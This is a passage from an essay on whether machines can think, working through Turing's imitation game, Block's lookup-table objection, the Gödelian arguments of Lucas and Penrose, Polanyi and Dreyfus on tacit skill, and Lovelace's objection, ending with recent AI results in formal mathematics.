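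Attfield thinks Collins's case looked weak to readers who shared the assumptions of the time, but Collins had one very good reply. Clarke believed that the soul takes up space, and if everything that takes up space has parts, Clarke's own argument implies that the soul cannot be conscious. In *Four Defences of a Letter to Mr. Dodwell*, Clarke called difficulties of this sort "wide of the main question" and wrote that if his proof was sound, the soul must be something that cannot be separated into parts. This doesn't answer Collins, who was giving a reason to doubt the proof. If God can make a soul that takes up space but has no separable parts, perhaps He can make a piece of matter like that.

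Clarke's principle about wholes has also become less plausible. A living bacterium, for example, is made of molecules that are not alive. Uzgalis observes that later discoveries in chemistry and biology, from organic molecules to one-celled organisms, show how many properties depend on organisation.

### Why water is easier than experience

A single molecule of water is not liquid, because it cannot flow or take the shape of its container. So a whole can have a property that all its parts lack, and Clarke needs some further reason to conclude that a brain made of unthinking particles does not think.

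A modern dualist can argue that matter cannot think by starting with an example of what physics can explain. Suppose a physicist knows how water molecules attract one another and how fast they are moving. In principle, she can work out that they will slide past one another without flying apart, and that fully explains why water is liquid.

Suppose she knows about every movement in the brain of a man eating a strawberry. She might work out that he will smile and reach for another, but it is much less clear how she could work out that the strawberry tastes of anything to him. The dualist says she never could, because facts about structure and movement imply only more facts about structure and movement. In the 1990s the philosopher David Chalmers named this difficulty the hard problem of consciousness. He argued that even a full account of what the brain does would not explain why any experience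 goes with it.

This argument is much better than Clarke's because the dualist no longer has to call the eye's power to see unreal. She can accept every emergent property in chemistry and biology and treat only experience as an exception.

A materialist can reply that a chemist in 1700 could not have deduced that water is liquid either. The dualist will say that the chemist only lacked information about molecules, while no further information about the brain would help explain experience. She may be right, but she is predicting that nobody will ever explain it, and Leibniz's prediction about gravity shows how hard such predictions are to get right.

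Even if she is right, matter might still have experiences. They might accompany certain arrangements of matter because of a basic law, much as in the secular version of Locke's suggestion. Chalmers takes the hard problem seriously and thinks that experience cannot be deduced from physical facts, but he also thinks that a silicon system organised in the right way would be conscious.

The comparison with water also narrows the dualist's claim. An engineer can use the behaviour of the parts to explain how a circuit adds two numbers or how a program finds a winning move in chess. If thinking means doing tasks like these, matter can think. The remaining dispute is over whether matter can have experiences.

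### The theological objection

Some people would say that discussing parts is irrelevant because thinking is a function of the immortal soul. They believe God has given a soul to every man and woman but not to any animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think. Turing gave this view as the first of the objections in his 1950 paper.

Turing rejected all of this but tried to answer it in theological terms. He thought the objection seriously restricted God's power. God could surely give a soul to an elephant, though we might expect Him to do it only along with a mutation that gave the elephant a suitable brain. Turing thought the same argument applied to machines, and that it sounds stranger only because we consider God less likely to find a machine suitable. Building thinking machines would be no more irreverent than having children, since in both cases people would be providing "mansions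 for the souls that He creates".

This is a good reply to anyone who says that a machine *could not* have a soul. It doesn't answer a believer who says only that God has not given one to any machine. But that believer needs some way of knowing where God has put souls. Descartes relied on conversation, which no longer separates people from machines. Others might rely on scripture, but Turing distrusted it as a guide to such questions. He recalled that people in Galileo's time had tried to refute the Copernican theory by citing a verse in which the sun stands still.

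### Good work and living brains

A dualist can admire the law firm's brief while denying that a mind produced it. Leibniz would have had no trouble doing so, since in a 1702 letter that Duncan quotes, he allowed that a machine might produce "the most wonderful things in the world" without perceiving them. Jefferson, the neurosurgeon who opposed Turing, demanded that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. This requirement concerns how the poem was written, and a reader could admire the poem without knowing whether the machine had met it.

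Experience might still matter for some kinds of work. Perhaps a therapist who has never been sad will give worse advice. But that is a claim about therapy, which we can check by seeing how patients get on but can't settle by arguing about matter.

The mill argument also applies to brains. If someone enlarged a brain until a visitor could walk through it, the visitor would find cells passing chemicals and electrical pulses to one another, and nothing that looked like a perception. Leibniz and Clarke accepted this result because they thought the soul did the thinking. But many people who doubt that computers could think also believe that the brain thinks without a soul. They cannot use the mill argument against computers, because it would also prove that their own brains don't think.

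They could say instead that living tissue has some special property that computers lack. Searle, for example, held that brains produce minds through their particular biology. This may be true, but anyone who says it concedes that matter can think, and the only question left is which kinds can. The property can't just be electrical activity, since computers have that too. Whoever proposes a property also has to show that thinking depends on it, because brains differ from computers in many ways that probably don't matter, such as being wet.

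## Turing's case for judging a machine by what it can do

Turing wanted to discuss a question that dualists and materialists could both answer by watching what a machine did.

Turing began his 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?" but within a paragraph replaced it with a question about how well a machine could play a game. To answer the original question, he would have had to define "machine" and "think". Taking the definitions from common usage would in effect have settled the matter by opinion poll, which he thought absurd. Later in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

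### The imitation game

A man, a woman and an interrogator play the first version of Turing's imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must work out from their answers which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. They type their answers so that their voices don't give them away.

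Suppose the interrogator asks X how long X's hair is. If X is the man, he might reply that his longest strands are about nine inches. The woman's best policy is probably to tell the truth. She gains nothing by adding that she is the woman, because the man can type the same thing.

Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as when a man and a woman were playing. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's work, thinks the game with the man and the woman provides a baseline for scoring the machine. If men fool the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, a machine does well if it also fools the interrogator in about 30. The usual reading is that the machine pretends to be a human being and the other player really is one. Some readers think the machine must pretend to be a woman, but Copeland finds this unlikely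 because Turing later has a man play the other part.

In 1952 Turing described a simpler version of his test (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Each member of a jury questions one hidden player, who may be a machine or a person. Turing included some people so that jurors could not avoid embarrassment by always answering "machine".

Typing also prevents the machine's body from affecting the result. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. But the interrogator can ask about almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate after 15 seconds, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764. Its answer, 105,621, is 100 too low. Turing did not point out the error, but he said later that a machine playing the game would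 make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

If the question "Can machines think?" is meaningless, it is hard to see how anyone could tell that the game is a good substitute for it. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, remarks that if he proposed asking whether machines can calculate square roots instead, people could fairly object that this was no use as a replacement. Turing admitted that he could not abandon the original question altogether, because people would disagree about the substitution. So he needed to argue that playing the game well has something to do with thinking, and most of his argument is in his replies to objections.

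### One computer that can imitate other machines

In 1950 no computer could hold a conversation. Turing said this did not matter, because he was asking whether there are *imaginable* computers that would do well. He could ask this because digital computers have a property called universality.

A discrete-state machine is one that jumps from one definite state to another, with nothing in between that matters. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of its three positions. This table describes everything the machine can do:

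| Position now | Next position, lever off | Next position, lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | on |

A digital computer can store this table. Given the wheel's starting position and when the lever is on, it can look up each next position and work out what the lamp would do. The same method works for any discrete-state machine with a finite number of states, since such a table describes it completely. The computer needs enough storage and has to work fast enough to keep up. By Turing's count, the computer then running at Manchester had about 10^50,000 possible states, compared with the wheel's three.

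If the original machine and the computer imitating it both played the game, an interrogator could not tell them apart. So Turing did not have to consider every possible kind of machine. He could pick one digital computer and ask whether it would play well with more storage, more speed and a suitable program. A particular computer that fails may only lack one of these. A critic who says that all digital computers must fail has to show that no program could succeed.

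Universality does not show that such a program exists, because a person may not be a discrete-state machine. Turing said that the nervous system certainly isn't one, since a small error about the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what happens next. But he thought the interrogator could not exploit this difference. His example was a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities. When asked for the value of π, it gives an answer close to 3.14. A digital computer could not predict that exact answer, but it could choose at random from values between 3.12 and 3.16, favouring 3.14. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell which machine had replied.

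The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* raises a fair objection to this reply. Someone who believes that only a continuous machine can really think will not care that a digital one can imitate it, and will conclude that the game is a bad test. It would be better to ask why they are so sure that thinking requires continuous quantities.

### A forecast for the year 2000

Turing predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The machines would therefore fool interrogators in at least 30% of these short games. A perfect imitation would fool them in half, because they could only guess. He expected the computers to need about 10^9 binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes, far less than a modern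 phone has.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that someone could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He presented both predictions as conjectures, which he said do no harm as long as nobody confuses them with proved facts.

No program had met the first forecast by 2000. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Turing could be wrong about when machines would play well and still be right that playing well is a good test. The five minutes and the 70% are only part of the forecast, so an examiner could demand longer games, expert interrogators and many more rounds. Success would then be much better evidence. Turing said in 1952 that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass an unrestricted test.

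Turing never said how long a game should last or how many games a machine had to play, so two people can agree about every result and still disagree about whether a machine has passed.

### Jefferson's sonnet

Jefferson (1949), in *The mind of mechanical man*, asked for more than a good imitation. A machine would have to write a sonnet from felt emotion and "know that it had written it". He thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. It could "artificially signal" such feelings, which he called an easy contrivance.

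Turing replied that in its most extreme form this argument would apply to people too. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, the same is true of a person. This is solipsism, the view that a person can be certain only of his own mind. Two solipsists would each believe that he was thinking and the other was not. Instead of arguing about it, Turing wrote, people usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

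Turing was sure that Jefferson did not want to be a solipsist and thought he would probably accept the game as a test. Teachers already use a similar test, the oral examination or viva voce, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagined giving such an examination to a machine that had written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day".

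The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says "a winter's day" would scan, but the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, would not mind the comparison. The machine says it doubts that the examiner is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

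To answer like this, the machine has to handle metre, what people find flattering, what a phrase suggests beyond its literal meaning, and questions that depend on its last answer. Turing thought Jefferson's phrase "an easy contrivance" meant something like a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He doubted that Jefferson would apply the phrase to a machine that could keep up this sort of conversation.

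This is a good reply to someone who suspects that the machine has memorised its poem. The senior partner in the earlier example did much the same when she asked the program which argument would fail without a certain clause. It is less good as a reply about feeling, because the machine can discuss winter without anything making it sad.

Jefferson could say that he credits other people with feelings partly because they behave as he does and partly because they have brains and bodies like his. A machine would share only the behaviour, so he could doubt that it feels anything without also doubting that other people do. He would still have to show that the shared biology matters.

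Turing agreed that consciousness was mysterious, and he did not claim that the game explained it. But he thought people could find out how well a machine played without solving that mystery first.

### Things a machine will never do

Other critics granted that machines could do everything Turing had mentioned, but said that no machine would ever do some other particular thing. Besides humour, love and strawberries and cream, their suggestions included being kind, telling right from wrong, making mistakes and learning from experience. Turing thought most of these critics were generalising from the limited machines they had seen, but he also answered some of the objections individually.

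Some critics complain that machines cannot make mistakes. Turing found this curious and was tempted to ask whether machines were any the worse for it. He took the critics to mean that an interrogator could expose the machine by setting it sums, because its answers would be too accurate. He replied that a suitably programmed machine would deliberately get some of them wrong. He also thought the critics were confusing two kinds of mistake. A machine makes an "error of functioning" when a part breaks, and philosophers can imagine a machine whose parts never break. It makes an "error of conclusion" when it produces a false statement, which can happen even when the machine is in perfect order. For example, it might sometimes reach a false conclusion by generalizing from a limited sample.

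Turing answered the claim that a machine could not think about itself by arguing that when a machine is solving an equation, the equation is in some sense its subject matter. A machine could be its own subject matter in the same sense, since people could use it to help write its own programs or to predict the effects of changing its parts. He answered the claim that machines' behaviour varies too little by saying that they only needed more storage.

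Turing wrote that someone might be able to make a machine enjoy strawberries, but that it would be idiotic to try. He thought a machine's inability to enjoy them mattered only because it might make it harder for people and machines to be friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an intelligent creature from another planet might not enjoy strawberries either, and nobody would conclude from this that it could not think.

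These replies work best where X is something people can observe. An audience can judge whether a machine's jokes are funny. But enjoyment is an experience, and showing that a machine behaves as if it enjoys something will not satisfy someone who doubts that it does. Turing noticed that many of these objections were Jefferson's argument in another form. If he described a method by which a machine could do X, people were unimpressed because they thought any mechanical method must be "really rather base". Lady Lovelace's objection, that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do, and the objection from mathematical logic are more serious because they give reasons why machines must fall short.

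### Why a machine could fail and still think

Copeland argues that Turing claimed only that passing the imitation game is sufficient for thinking. People often say that Turing defined thinking as passing the game, but a definition would also make passing necessary, so that everything that thinks would pass. Copeland compares passing with breathing. Anyone who is breathing spontaneously is alive, but a patient on a ventilator may be alive too.

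Turing saw that the game could be unfair to machines. A man trying to pass for a computer would give himself away at once with his slow, inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but lose because the interrogator noticed how unlike human thinking it was. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play well. An honest machine could also fail, since it would have to say yes if asked whether it was a machine.

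So if a program fails the test, that alone does not show that it does not think. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, quotes further evidence that Turing was not offering a definition of thinking. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said that he did not want to give one, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that thinking was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

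Proudfoot also disagrees with the common view that Turing thought thinking was just behaviour. She starts from his 1948 report, which describes an early version of the game using chess. A weak chess player plays either another weak player or a "paper machine", which is a person following a chess program by hand, and may find it hard to tell which. In the same passage Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Proudfoot concludes that, for Turing, whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on how people respond to it.

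The passage supports her reading, but Turing also pointed out that one man may consider a machine intelligent while another, who has discovered the rules it follows, does not. This is awkward for the view that intelligence depends on people's responses, because someone then has to say whose responses count.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that a machine could, in principle, pass Turing's test by looking up every reply in an enormous "dictionary". The philosopher Ned Block developed the objection in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), and philosophers often call his machine Blockhead.

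Block began by making the test harder, because he thought human judges were too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore left out the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a sensible reply. He considered the view that a thing is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type.

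The actor who pretends to be in pain is no counterexample to this view, since it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block described a machine that would do just that:

1. A large team of programmers writes down every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might base these replies on what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.
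2. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
3. The interrogator types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people can type only a limited number in an hour. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it there.

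He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. But Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Once people learn this, they stop treating his brilliant moves as evidence that he is intelligent.

Block accepts that something can be intelligent without working as people do. He says that if we met Martians who wrote for our journals and traded with us, and then discovered that their minds worked quite differently from ours, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies do not count as thinking.

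### How large the table would be

Nobody could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, even a conversation of 200 words, about a minute of talk, has 20,000^200 possible strings, or about 10^860.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish. But if only ten words made sense at each place, there would still be 10^200 strings. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the table would fill 10^120 universes.

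Block also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types half of the 200 words, the table only has to cover the possible variations in those 100 words. It then needs about 10^100 entries, which is still about 10^20 for every atom in the observable universe.

Block estimated that there are 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) allowed the interrogator longer remarks and calculated that a table for 50 exchanges would have about 10^17,500 entries.

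### What an impossible machine can refute

Block knew that his machine might be physically impossible, but he thought logical possibility was enough because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and an imaginary example can refute a claim of that kind. For example, we can refute the claim that "bachelor" means a man who lives alone by imagining an unmarried man who lives with his sister. To refute the claim that every bachelor on a particular street lives alone, however, we would have to find a real bachelor there who doesn't.

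Copeland replies that Turing was making the second kind of claim. Turing's claim that machines which play the game well think had to be true only in the actual world, where nobody can store Block's table or search it in time. The mathematician Max Newman had made a similar point to Turing in the 1952 broadcast, remarking that it would be easy to write a program that found the best chess move by examining every possible game, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that the question of time would involve "all the real technical difficulty".

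This seems right as a defence of Turing, but it does not refute Block's main point. If two machines could give the same replies while only one was thinking, thinking cannot simply be the capacity to give those replies.

McDermott questions whether the table would be unintelligent. He imagines that engineers write a program that models a human mind, and that we agree it has thoughts. Programmers often make a program faster by working out its answers beforehand and storing them. If they did this for every possible conversation, they would end up with Block's table. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with whatever thoughts we credited to the original program. One could answer that the thinking happened when the original program worked out the replies, and that looking them up later is like reading out a crossword someone else has solved. Even so, his example makes it less obvious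 that the table has nothing to do with thought.

### Good evidence without proof

Shieber accepts that Block is right as a matter of logic, but argues that a test can still make it overwhelmingly likely that a machine is not using such a table. In his example, someone throws 100 darts at random at a board that is partly red, and 75 land in the red. If red covered less than half the board, that many hits would happen less than about once in 500 attempts. For 750 hits out of 1,000, it would be about once in 10^27. Similarly, a machine that replies sensibly in most of a random sample of conversations can almost certainly do so in a large share of all possible conversations.

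A machine that had memorised its replies would therefore need to store a vast number of conversations. Physicists have estimated that the universe can hold at most about 10^120 bits of information. Shieber shows that even if the universe could hold 10^200 bits, a conversation of about 140 words would be long enough to expose a machine that relied on memory alone. At a normal speaking rate, such a conversation takes less than a minute.

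His calculation assumes the questions are a random sample of everything someone could ask. Real interrogators choose from a much narrower range, and a machine might do well on popular subjects and badly on others. A skilled interrogator can partly make up for this by following up weak answers and asking about unusual subjects.

The argument also rules out only one kind of cheating. Block suggested that a smaller table with a bag of tricks might do as well as most people, who are often bored or confused and sometimes ignore the question. McDermott replied that nobody has found tricks that come close to making the table small enough, and that anyone who seriously tried would end up working on how language and knowledge fit together. His reply makes simple trickery less plausible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some other method, neither a table nor real thought, could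 still produce a convincing imitation.

For this reason the philosopher James Moor treated success in the game as evidence that a machine thinks, but evidence that later findings could outweigh. If a machine passed and someone then found a person secretly typing its answers, everyone would change their minds. After many hard games, an interrogator may have little chance of being wrong about a machine, but she would still learn something by examining how it works inside.

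## The case that machines will always fall short of human thought

Leibniz could have admired a machine's work and still denied that it perceived anything. Other philosophers have argued that machines must do worse than people at something, which a good enough machine could disprove. One of their arguments comes from mathematical logic and another from skills that people have but can't explain. The oldest comes from a remark Ada Lovelace made in 1843 about a computer that nobody finished building.

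### A sentence the machine cannot prove

A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove.

Call the system F. Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about what F proves. He used this to build a sentence, G, which means in effect "F does not prove G". The argument then runs:

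1. Suppose F proves G. Checking a proof is a finite piece of arithmetic, so F also proves that it has proved G.
2. But G means that F does not prove G. So F has now proved both G and its negation, which makes it inconsistent.
3. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
4. That is what G means. So if F is consistent, G is true.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought this showed that minds are not machines. Suppose someone tells Lucas that he is a machine and that everything he can prove is a theorem of F. Lucas works out G, follows the argument and sees that G is true. F cannot prove G, so Lucas is not F. He could do the same with any other proposed system.

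The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that brains must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he hoped that a future theory of quantum gravity would explain it. Because his conclusion relies on a physical process rather than a soul, a materialist can accept the argument as easily as a dualist can.

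### What Lucas can see

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the main reply in 1960. Because of the "if" in step 4, the argument establishes only that G is true *if F is consistent*. F can prove this conditional statement too, because the reasoning uses only arithmetic that F contains, so Lucas has not yet proved anything that the machine can't.

Deriving G from the conditional requires establishing that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, F cannot prove its own consistency, because it can already prove the conditional and would then be able to prove G. Lucas therefore outdoes the machine only if he can establish that F is consistent.

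Lucas might be able to prove that a small, familiar system is consistent. But F is supposed to cover everything he could ever prove, so it would be about as complicated as he is, and he has never seen its rules. If he were F, proving F consistent would mean proving that his own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. People are not good at this, and Gottlob Frege is an example. He spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms were inconsistent.

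Lucas answered that people are basically consistent because they give up a claim when they notice a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent machine would go on to prove anything. But a programmer can write a program that also withdraws a claim when it finds a contradiction. And people who fix the contradictions they notice may still hold others they haven't noticed.

In his second book Penrose tried to avoid the difficulty. Roughly, he asked the reader to suppose "I am F" and to add that supposition to F, making a larger system. If I know that my reasoning is sound, I can see that the larger system is sound too, and so that its own Gödel sentence is true. The larger system can't prove that sentence, yet I have just proved it from the same supposition. Penrose concluded that the supposition must be false. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the mistaken assumption is instead that I know my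 reasoning is sound. A reasoner who claims to know this can already derive a contradiction, without supposing that it is a machine.

Turing had considered the argument before either of them. In his 1950 paper he accepted that every machine has limits of this kind, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. People often give wrong answers themselves. He had already said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem concerns systems that never contradict themselves, and a machine that guesses and sometimes gets things wrong is not such a system. It could assert G along with its other guesses.

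He also pointed out that a person who finds a sentence one machine can't prove has beaten only that machine. An engineer can build another with G as an extra axiom. That machine has its own Gödel sentence, which a third machine could have as an axiom, and so on, so nobody can beat all of them at once. Lucas could fairly answer that he needs to beat only the machine he is supposed to be, but then he again has to prove his own consistency.

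Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his incompleteness theorems than Lucas did. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human mind could ever solve. He preferred the first possibility but did not think he had proved it.

Even if Lucas were right, very little would follow about how well machines can do thinking work. The Gödel sentence that a machine as complicated as a brain could not prove would be far too long to write down, and mathematicians have no use for it. Penrose's claim is easier to refute, because he thought that mathematical understanding in general depends on something computers lack. If he is right, we would expect computers to do badly at hard, original mathematics.

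### Skills that nobody can write down

Turing called another objection the argument from informality of behaviour. Nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every possible situation. A driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. He might decide it's safest to stop, and that decision may cause another problem later.

As Turing set it out, the argument was that a man who lived by a definite set of rules would be no better than a machine, but there are no such rules, so men cannot be machines. This is like arguing that because every dog is a mammal and cats are not dogs, cats are not mammals. Turing thought people missed the mistake because they confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", are instructions a person can know and follow, while laws of behaviour, such as "if you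 pinch him he will squeak", are laws of nature applied to a human body. People could lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be governed by laws of behaviour.

People also could not be sure of finding such laws of behaviour by observation. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its output to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

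Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, described the same gap between skill and rules from the skilled person's point of view. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face from thousands but cannot say how they do it. In an earlier book he worked out that a cyclist stays upright by steering towards the side on which she is falling, and that for a given tilt the sharpness of the turn should vary inversely with the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

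Programmers seem unable to automate a task when the people who can do it can't explain how. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used this idea to explain which jobs computers had taken over. He argued that clerks and bookkeepers had lost work to computers because much of it followed procedures that someone could write down. Cleaning a hotel room and persuading a client both take tacit knowledge, so employment had grown in low-paid and high-paid jobs while shrinking in those between.

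In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers, who at the time mostly wrote rules by hand, had misunderstood expertise. In his view, a beginner at chess or driving follows rules, but an expert no longer needs them and just sees what the situation calls for. He thought writing more rules wouldn't help, because someone would then need rules for when each rule applies, and further rules for applying those.

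In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel illustrated the difficulty of translation with the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a boy who finds his toy box. To see that "pen" means a playpen here, a translator has to know that toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Nobody could list all the facts of this kind that a translator might need. Douglas Lenat began trying in 1984 with his Cyc project, but after decades of work and millions of hand-written entries, Cyc still had nothing like an adult's common sense.

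Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he was criticising, but his particular predictions were less accurate. A chess program beat him in 1967, and he listed translation among the activities he thought computers could not manage at all.

### Learning the skill without the rule

Programmers avoided the difficulty by no longer writing the rules. To make a program that recognises faces, an engineer starts with a network of simple calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers, which are random at first. The network receives two photographs and guesses whether they show the same person. A training procedure compares the guess with the right answer and changes each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After many millions of examples the guesses are good, although nobody has written any rules about facial features.

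Polanyi's observation still holds. People can't say how they recognise a friend, and engineers usually can't say how the network does it either. But we can no longer assume that a person must be able to state a rule before a machine can have the skill. The network follows rules at every step, but they are rules for multiplying and adding. In Turing's terms, they resemble laws of behaviour more than rules of conduct.

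Turing had suggested something like this in 1950, when he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. Autor also saw that machine learning might get round Polanyi's paradox, although in 2014 he found its results patchy. Language models now translate the sentence about the toy box correctly.

### Bodies and situations

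Dreyfus anticipated this reply in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 reissue of his book. He asked why networks that learn from examples should generalise as people do, since any set of examples fits many patterns. He liked a story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did very well, but then someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on one kind of day and those without tanks on another, so it had learned to recognise the weather. Dreyfus thought that people find the same things similar because they have similar bodies, needs and upbringings, and that a machine with none of these would keep picking the wrong pattern.

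This was a reasonable worry, and engineers still find networks that have learned to rely on irrelevant features like the weather. But language models learn from an enormous amount of text by people who have bodies, and they seem to pick up from it much of the human sense of what matters. A defender of Dreyfus can say that this sense is borrowed, which may well be true and may explain some failures, but a model can still use it to produce a good translation.

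Dreyfus's defenders have a stronger case where little of the relevant knowledge is written down. Someone planning a wedding has to notice that the bride's uncle went quiet when she mentioned a certain cousin, and move one of them to another table. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that AI might be able to solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Dreyfus would not have found that odd, because a mathematical problem comes with its terms defined and its solution is the same whoever reads it.

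The philosopher John Haugeland made a deeper version of this point in 1979, when he wrote that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn". The wedding planner cares whether the day goes well, and perhaps she notices the uncle because she cares. If so, a machine that cares about nothing should miss things that she catches, and people can test whether it does.

### Lady Lovelace's objection

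Ada Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, might one day compose elaborate music. But she warned readers not to expect too much of it. She wrote that the engine could not "originate" anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow analysis, by which she meant mathematics, but it had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

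Turing answered that when Ada Lovelace said the Analytical Engine could not originate anything, she was describing only that machine. She had no reason to think that any machine could learn, but her remark did not show that none could. He also doubted that people are original in this sense, since a person's original work may only develop what teachers taught them or follow from well-known general principles.

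Some people say that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had calculated in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. For example, a programmer can know every line of a program without being able to predict what it will do.

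This is a good answer about surprise, but a weather forecast can also surprise people, and nobody calls it original. Lovelace's remark about truths gives a better test. If a machine finds a mathematical truth no person knew, by a route no person gave it, it has done what she thought the engine could not.

### Following a proof and finding one

Machines have checked mathematical proofs for decades. A person writes a proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Many mathematicians now use a language called Lean. Translating a known proof into Lean can take an enormous amount of work, because human proofs leave out steps that experts find obvious.

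One such case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor. In August 2026 a team of agents running on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, produced a version of the proof in Lean in eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one line that stated the goal. The ideas in the proof, however, came from Wiles and the mathematicians he built on. Lovelace, who had said that a machine could follow analysis, could have accepted this result without changing her mind.

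She would have had more trouble with the math papers OpenAI released on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to an internal model and published papers on 372 of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by the time Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote. According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

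The model evidently failed on most of the 4,000 problems, but these were open problems, which no human mathematician had yet solved.

### Two old questions in optimization

On November 24 OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming. Huiberts, who works in optimization, calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Linear programming is finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make from a fixed supply of steel and labour.

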